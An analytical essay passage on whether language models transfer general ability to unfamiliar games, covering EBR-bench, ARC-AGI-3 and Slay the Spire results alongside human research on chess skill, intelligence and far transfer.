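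A reader commenting on the essay suggested a different purpose for the same training. Pretraining on varied text gave models a broad understanding of the world, and practice in enough varied environments might likewise teach them to work out what to do in a new situation, taking notes as they go. On this view, laboratories teach one skill after another partly because the variety may eventually produce transfer. The reader accepted that models need far more data than people do, but pointed out that tens of thousands of copies could collect it at once.

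Patel's argument and the data explanation both predict that models will play chess badly until somebody trains them to play well. The reader's suggestion about notes is easier to test separately, by having a model play an obscure game many times.

### Learning an obscure board game

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. It is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good play, and it involves very little spatial reasoning. For EBR-bench, Epoch AI had models play the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the models could use the earlier ones to experiment.

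In its first results, from July 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced person had achieved.

Much of the gap came from poor handling of "fatigue". Each player starts with a deck of 24 cards, every point of fatigue removes one, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula, presumably because the player also uses up one card per round:

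rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each took 2.1 fatigue per round and got about 7.7 rounds, roughly half as many in which to complete objectives. Random play takes 3.5 fatigue per round and lasts about 5.3 rounds.

The models also experimented too little. Players choose their cards before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. A coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but every model used a single type in at least half of its exploratory playthroughs, and some used no other type.

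A strategy guide with an experienced player's advice raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. The models had trouble using good advice, so poor note-taking cannot have been the only problem. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions, which helped more.

Epoch AI thought that focused training would probably improve the models' play and that companies had not made it a priority. Epoch AI took the results as evidence that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". This is similar to the argument from weak chess play, but far less has been written about this game than about chess.

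The models' first playthroughs support a less pessimistic view. Epoch AI guessed that a new human player would complete 0 to 8 objectives, usually towards the lower end, and expected the models to do better than many beginners. The models' scores had also risen modestly over the previous year, because newer models started from a higher level. Immediate transfer had apparently improved, but learning from practice had not.

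EBR-bench tests only what a model can learn with its weights fixed. Critics of the argument from weak chess might have hoped for the opposite result, a weak start followed by rapid learning, but they usually mean learning through further training.

#### Later results

The conclusion that models could not learn from practice soon needed revision. Generality Labs, an auditing organisation, reviewed the test at the end of July. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Generality Labs praised the game as a benchmark but thought the set-up held back the models' learning. The models often left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. Generality Labs suggested forcing the models to reorganise their notes, but Epoch AI declined because it considered keeping good notes part of the ability it wanted to measure.

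The scaffold also had large effects. When a conversation approaches a set length, the software compresses the earlier part into a summary (compaction). GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens than when it happened near the model's limit. That difference is almost three objectives, about as much as the first strategy guide had added. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the 250,000-token threshold.

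Epoch AI also began to measure learning directly:

learning score = best of two playthroughs after eight for practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* then identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's earlier gain presumably did not count because it appeared in only one setting.

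The human figures come from 13 people who finished an experiment in July and August. Some already knew the game. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour, with bonuses for high scores, and gave them nearly the same information as the models. Because people cannot forget their practice and start again, Epoch AI compared their last two playthroughs with their first two. The participants knew that the first two would not count and may have tried less hard on them, which would inflate their learning scores and make the comparison unfair to the models. The transcripts showed no sign of this.

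All three models that Ou names came out after Epoch AI published the benchmark, so their developers could have trained them on the game. Such training would not easily explain their learning scores, because a model that already knows the game scores higher without practice as well as after it, and has less left to learn. Training on the game would more easily explain a rise in total scores.

The improvement more likely came from practice at keeping notes during other long tasks. If so, it is an example of transfer of learning ability, in the limited form that needs no change to the weights. A comparable chess test would let a model study its lost games, write notes and consult them in the next match.

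Patel had expected human-level continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience, to take another five to ten years. Ou's result doesn't refute this forecast, because ten playthroughs of one game are much less demanding than months in a job. But the result does mean the July finding no longer describes the leading models.

#### One overpowered card

GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises his reports. The card let it bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential.

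Epoch AI banned the card in September because it did not want the test to depend on finding "one weird trick", though it accepted that Astra's approach was legitimate. The best human player had used the same card. Several other leading or near-leading models scored about as well without the card as with it, so their results from before and after the ban are probably comparable.

The ban makes sense for a test of broad skill, but Astra's success with the card is valuable evidence about transfer. The game was obscure and several strong models had missed the trick, so Astra is unlikely to have found it by recalling published advice. A perfect score doesn't show how well Astra handled the rest of the game, but finding a decisive combination under unfamiliar rules is something one would expect from general ability.

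#### Memory and unfamiliar puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3 gives further reason to consider the scaffold's effect. ARC Prize scores models on how few actions they need, as a measure of how much experience they require in a new environment. The test therefore measures learning within an unfamiliar game, while EBR-bench also measures improvement from one long playthrough to the next.

GPT-6 Astra's overall score depended on how the test handled its memory. Willison notes that it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with one that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's scaffold preserved Astra's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. It cost about $19,000 to run, instead of $26,000. A model that appears unable to learn may therefore be losing what it has learned from one step to the next.

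### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of opponents. Epoch AI's SpireClimb test requires a model to plan over a long run and to click the right things on the screen. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models won over 90 per cent of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. Leading models could barely beat the game only months earlier.

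| Player | Original game, easiest setting | Original game, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | over 90% | 20% | not given |
| Top human players (estimates) | not given | 85% | about 95% |

The gap between 98 and 17 per cent shows that whether a model seems good or bad at a game can depend on the difficulty setting. Judged only on the easiest setting, GPT-6 Astra would seem nearly perfect. In chess, too, a model may beat an engine every time at one level and hardly ever at another.

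The original game is almost ten years old, so models have learned a lot about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won twice as often at the sequel's hardest setting as at the original's, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Human results allow a rough correction for the difference.

A player who wins 85 per cent of runs has odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. At 95 per cent, the odds are 19 to 1, about 3.4 times higher. If the easier setting multiplied Astra's odds by the same factor, its win rate should rise as follows:

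odds = (0.17 / 0.83) × 3.35 ≈ 0.69

win rate = 0.69 / 1.69 ≈ 41%

Its actual win rate was 35 per cent. On this estimate, knowing less about the sequel lowered the win rate by only about six percentage points, and even that could be due to chance or to errors in the human estimates. The human players had also spent less time with the sequel, which complicates the comparison. Still, Mantell and Stewart seem right that the models' scores on the original did not come solely from prior knowledge.

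SpireClimb measures how often a model wins, not how much it improves with practice, so it is mainly evidence about immediate transfer. The sequel provides better evidence than the original because the models know less about it. But the two games share a genre and presumably much of their strategy, so success at the sequel could come partly from what models had read about the original. That would be much narrower transfer than transfer from mathematics.

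### Whether chess is typical

GPT-6 Astra's results in chess and these other games can be compared only relative to the human figures, because the measures differ.

| Game | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | estimated FIDE rating of 1763 | grandmasters, 2536 to 2653 |
| Slay the Spire, hardest setting | wins 17% of runs | top players, about 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2, hardest setting | wins 35% of runs | top players, about 95% |
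| Earthborne Rangers, before the card ban | perfect score on over half of attempts | best player, 21 out of 21 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels | median tester |

Astra is far below the best people at chess and Slay the Spire but compares much better at Earthborne Rangers and the ARC Prize puzzles, perhaps partly because people have practised the second pair much less. Participants in the Earthborne Rangers experiment could play for at most 60 hours, while the best chess and Slay the Spire players have presumably played for thousands. By this comparison, chess looks like one of several games in which a capable beginner still loses to an expert, rather than a peculiar weakness.

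Astra's perfect scores relied on one card, so they exaggerate its general skill at Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI still reports that the newest models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. The human comparison groups also differ between games. The figures for chess and Slay the Spire come from elite players, while the ARC-AGI-3 figure comes from a median tester.

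The other models are less consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol slightly outperformed Astra at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire, and Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher chess rating. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the best language models at chess, yet it failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers. A model that is strong at one game may therefore be weak at another or slow to learn it, so a conclusion about transfer should not depend on a single game.

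### Features of a good test game

Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers because it wanted a game at which models started out weak but nothing obvious prevented them from improving. Its reasons, together with the secrecy of Mystery Game Puzzles, suggest five desirable features in a test of this kind.

Obscure games make better tests because people have written little about them, so a model has less to recall. An invented game is better still, provided its rules are not just those of a familiar game with superficial changes. However, obscure games have few human experts, so it is harder to compare models with experts as is done in chess.

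A model may fail at a video game because it misreads the screen or clicks in the wrong place. A text game removes these causes of failure, though it can introduce smaller ones, such as misreading a chess position written in FEN. Earthborne Rangers has a map, so Epoch AI gave models with poor vision a text tool for finding routes.

A program should be able to score the game's result without relying on another model's opinion. But this also makes the game suitable for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so a company that wanted a better score could train on the same measure the researcher uses.

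The game should be **learnable**, meaning that players can improve through practice, and the scale should leave room for improvement. The easiest setting of Slay the Spire leaves GPT-6 Astra almost no room. The game should also reward several skills, so that a single discovery isn't enough to master it. To measure learning, researchers need to compare performance with and without practice, as Epoch AI's learning score does.

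Keeping a game undisclosed reduces the incentive that a public benchmark creates, but it also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. The audit of EBR-bench found a bug in the game's software, which Epoch AI then fixed. The designers of a secret game would need to show it to an auditor who agreed not to reveal it.

None of Epoch AI's four game tests has all of these features.

| Test | Obscure | Textual | Checkable | Measures learning from practice | Undisclosed |
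|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess Puzzles | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | Partly, as a variant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EBR-bench | Yes | Almost entirely | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpireClimb | No, though the sequel is new | No | Yes | No | No |

A researcher could combine the advantages of EBR-bench and Mystery Game Puzzles by commissioning a new card game, keeping it private and having models and people play it repeatedly. The first attempts would measure immediate transfer, and the improvement after practice would measure learning. Isolating the effect of mathematics would still require a controlled comparison. The game also wouldn't stay completely secret, because a company's servers process every position shown to its model, so the researcher would have to change the cards or rules occasionally.

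## Transfer in human chess players

Suppose an excellent mathematician learns the rules of chess one evening and visits a chess club the next day. She will almost certainly lose nearly every game. The argument from weak chess seems to apply to her as well as to a language model, since she is strong in a field that draws on some of the same abilities as chess, has had no chess training, and plays poorly. Her mathematical training may well have done little for her chess, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

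Weak chess play can therefore be evidence of little transfer without being evidence of little general ability. How sound the comparison with people is depends on how much general ability helps them at chess and whether training in one demanding subject improves their performance in another. Psychologists have studied both questions, mostly in schoolchildren and people who already play chess.

### Intelligence and chess skill

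In 2007 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two co-authors claimed that experts' results in chess and several other fields were unrelated to their IQ. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) tested such claims by combining 19 studies with a total of 1,779 participants. It measured how closely each cognitive ability was related to chess skill using a correlation, r, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the differences in chess skill that the ability accounts for.

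| Ability | Group | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | Everyone | 0.24 |
| Fluid reasoning | Average age under 18 | 0.32 |
| Fluid reasoning | Adults | 0.11 |
| Fluid reasoning | Unranked players | 0.32 |
| Fluid reasoning | Ranked players | 0.14 |
| Numerical ability | Everyone | 0.35 |
| Verbal ability | Everyone | 0.19 |
| Visuospatial ability | Everyone | 0.13 |

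Fluid reasoning thus accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in chess skill (0.24²), and numerical ability for about 12 per cent. These relationships are weak, but Ericsson and his co-authors were wrong if they meant that none exists at any level.

The correlation seems to be weaker still among adults and ranked players. However, all the adults in these samples were ranked and most of the young people were not, so the data cannot separate the effect of age from that of skill. The studies also measured chess skill differently, using ratings for ranked players and nearly always a chess test for the others. Ranked players had unusually similar ratings, which lowers any correlation, but correcting for this would raise theirs only from 0.14 to about 0.19.

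A rough calculation converts the correlations into rating points:

expected rating advantage = r × (standard deviations above average in ability) × (standard deviation of ratings)

Suppose a mathematician is two standard deviations above average in numerical ability, which puts her in the top 2 or 3 per cent. If numerical ability correlates with chess skill at r = 0.35, and Elo ratings have the standard deviation of 200 points that Burgoyne and colleagues give, her expected advantage is 140 points. If casual players vary twice as much, it is 280 points. ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* puts beginners at about 1,000 and average club players at about 1,600, so even 280 points is less than half of the gap between them.

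The correlation could be higher among complete beginners, because differences in practice have not yet affected their skill. One of the 19 studies found a correlation of 0.47 between an intelligence test and a chess test in children who had just started chess. It had only 21 participants, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75.

A newer study of novices supports the opposite view. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with 51 university students with 6 to 24 months of basic chess training. The researchers estimated each student's rating from ten chess puzzles and tested their planning, mental flexibility and visual memory. The best predictor of a student's rating was how accurately they could rebuild a real chess position after seeing it for five seconds, which explained 35 per cent of the variation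 in ratings. Planning time on a puzzle with stacked discs did not predict rating.

This result weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument's second premise, that chess draws on general abilities such as planning ahead. A short disc puzzle measures planning only narrowly, and good recall of positions may result from chess skill rather than cause it. Also, the students' average score was still typical of novices after at least six months of training.

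### Chess lessons and school results

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than people who don't play, according to Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues in *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument*. Chess may improve cognitive ability, or more able people may be more likely to take it up. Experiments with chess lessons can distinguish between these explanations. They test transfer from chess to mathematics, while the argument about language models concerns transfer in the opposite direction, but more closely related human evidence is scarce.

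Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related subjects such as geometry and calculus, from far transfer, between subjects with little in common. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth theorized in 1901 that transfer depends on how many elements two subjects share, which implies that far transfer should be rare.

The early experiments on chess looked encouraging. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined 24 studies with 2,788 young people who had chess lessons and 2,433 who did not. They expressed the benefit as

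g = (average of the chess group − average of the control group) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for sample size. The overall benefit was 0.34. It was 0.38 for mathematics, which would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 65 per cent of the control group, and 0.25 for reading.

Most of these studies compared chess with ordinary lessons. A new activity with an enthusiastic instructor may make children more motivated, and teachers who expect an improvement may help produce one. To rule out these effects, a study needs an active control group, whose members do something equally novel, such as learning another game. None of the 24 studies combined random assignment, tests before and after the lessons, an active control group, and a second control group that did nothing extra.

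A much larger trial in England found no benefit. *Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016) followed 4,009 pupils in 100 schools. In the schools that taught chess, children aged 9 and 10 had 30 hours of lessons from experienced players, usually in place of subjects such as music or physical education. A year after the lessons ended, they did no better than pupils in the other schools in national tests of mathematics, reading or science.

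The trial was large enough to detect a benefit of the size that the earlier studies had reported. The final comparison covered 1,965 chess pupils and 1,900 others, or about 39 per school. If 15 per cent of the variation in scores lay between schools (an illustrative figure), the 95 per cent margin would be about

1.96 × √[(1/1965 + 1/1900) × (1 + 38 × 0.15)] ≈ 0.16 standard deviations

A lasting benefit of 0.38 would have been obvious. But Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017) point out in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* that the benefit might have faded before the test. Foley belonged to the charity that gave the lessons. Sala and colleagues also object that the test was too easy to show an improvement, since about half the pupils scored above 75 per cent. This explains the result less well, because Jerrim and colleagues also found no benefit among children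 eligible for free school meals, who usually score lower and have more room to improve. The trial had no active control group, but this would normally make chess look more beneficial than it is.

Two Italian experiments compared chess lessons with lessons in another game. In the first, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), 53 children had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had 25 hours of checkers, and 98 had only their normal lessons. On a six-question mathematics test, the adjusted averages were 1.64 for the chess group, 1.75 for the checkers group and 1.83 for the others, differences that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment replaced checkers with Go and took some of the time for both games from mathematics and science. Chess again brought no significant benefit, but because each condition had only one class,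 the experiment could not separate the effect of a game from differences between the classes.

*The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-cognitive Outcomes* (Islam, Lee and Nicholas, 2021) found that a chess programme in Bangladesh improved children's mathematics scores. But the broader evidence is less favourable. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues) combined earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, music, video games and chess, and found that the average far transfer was zero after adjusting for placebo effects and publication bias.

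If that is right, a lack of far transfer cannot by itself show a lack of general intelligence, because people have general intelligence and show little far transfer. This weakens the strongest version of the argument against language models. It does not support the idea that training in mathematics makes them better at chess, and if anything makes that idea less likely.

The human trials also involved very little training by the standards of machine learning. Years of intensive mathematics might improve an adult's chess even if thirty hours of chess lessons do nothing for a child's mathematics, but no trial has tested this by assigning people to years of mathematics. Transfer may also work differently in language models. Some small models improved at mathematics after training on simple games, whereas the English schoolchildren did not improve at mathematics after chess lessons.

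Some people nevertheless excel in several fields. Sala and colleagues attribute this to greater cognitive ability, which helps people learn any subject faster, rather than to transfer. A person may have much of that ability before studying any particular subject. A language model starts with random weights, so if it learns new subjects quickly, earlier training must have given it that ability. The nearest equivalent in a model to the mathematician's intelligence is therefore learning ability transferred from earlier training. A match against an engine is a poor measure of that ability, just as the mathematician's first evening at the chess club is a poor measure of her intelligence.

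### What chess masters remember

Research on memory helps explain why general ability counts for so little without practice. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many possible moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but are better at thinking of the right ones. Masters could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

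Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. For middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master correctly placed about 16 pieces at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

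Their explanation was that players store familiar groups of pieces as single units, called chunks. Someone who can hold about five chunks in mind will remember only five pieces if each chunk is one piece, but 20 or more if each is a group of four or five. The master has no better memory in general, but has learned these groups through years of practice. Recognising a group also brings promising moves to mind.

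The experiment had one player at each level, too few to rule out a small effect of skill in random positions, and later work found one. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for up to ten seconds. The strongest group remembered more than the weakest in every experiment except the 1973 study. If skill made no difference, the probability of the strongest group doing better in at least 12 of the 13 would be 14/8192, or about 0.0017. The advantage is small, though. Players rated 400 points higher remember about one more piece in random positions, compared with about five more in real ones. They probably have this advantage because they know so many patterns that a few appear in random positions by chance.

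Language models also do much worse when testers arrange the pieces randomly, and one interpretation is that they have memorised familiar positions without understanding the game. But human masters also rely heavily on familiar patterns, and they understand chess very well. The two results are not equivalent, because the human tests measured memory and the language model tests measured move choice. A master who cannot remember a random position after seeing it for five seconds can still find a legal move while looking at the board.

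Even within chess, players' expertise carries over only partly to openings outside their speciality, according to research cited by Sala and Gobet (2017). If a strong player loses some skill in an unfamiliar opening, it would be surprising if skill in algebra helped much there.

### The mathematician's second week

So far the comparison with people favours the critics of the argument, but it favours them less once the mathematician starts to play regularly. She learns the rules in about an hour. After that she rarely makes an illegal move, apart from occasionally overlooking a check, and after a few dozen games she no longer leaves her queen open to capture. This is chess teachers' everyday experience rather than a measured result, but few of them would dispute it.

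Many language models have been worse than the mathematician at following the rules, breaking ones that they could state. Lack of chess practice does not explain this well, since the mathematician has had hardly any either. The leading models of late 2026 make illegal moves far less often, so the contrast now applies mainly to older models and to models that answer without much reasoning.

Some models from late 2026 improve at an obscure card game when they can take notes, over about as many attempts as a chess beginner might need to stop giving pieces away. A chess version of that test should include a matched group of human beginners.

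The models look worse when we consider how much more chess they have read than the mathematician, who has read only a page of rules. Suppose a leading model saw a million game records in training. At five minutes per game, a person would need about nine and a half years without sleep to read them all. If a model with that much exposure plays like a beginner, it has learned very little per game.

However, the beginner has other advantages, including decades of seeing and handling objects and probably some experience with other board games. She can also see the pieces while she thinks, whereas most models get a line of text in FEN notation. A fairer test would give beginners the same line of text and no board, then count their illegal moves. I expect they would make many more than they do with a board, though probably fewer than the weaker models make.

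 Human beginners have one more handicap in this comparison, which is that they are a low standard for the newest models.

*UniMaia* (2026) reports that the median Lichess rapid rating was near 1400 in early 2026, and that most active players were rated between about 900 and 1900. Many such players practise a good deal; *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 3.1 million active Chess.com users attempted an average of 490 puzzles each in one year. Claude Fable 5.2, at 1867 on the Lichess scale, is near the top of the range of most active players, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2243, is well above it. The comparison is approximate because the ratings come from different kinds of games. On Epoch AI's puzzles, the best model of July 2026 also scored within the range of five experienced players' scores.

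A mathematician who had not practised chess would have almost no chance against either model. Lack of practice can explain the weak play of 2025, but not the much better play of late 2026. The human evidence makes chess-specific training a more likely explanation for the improvement than transfer from mathematics alone.
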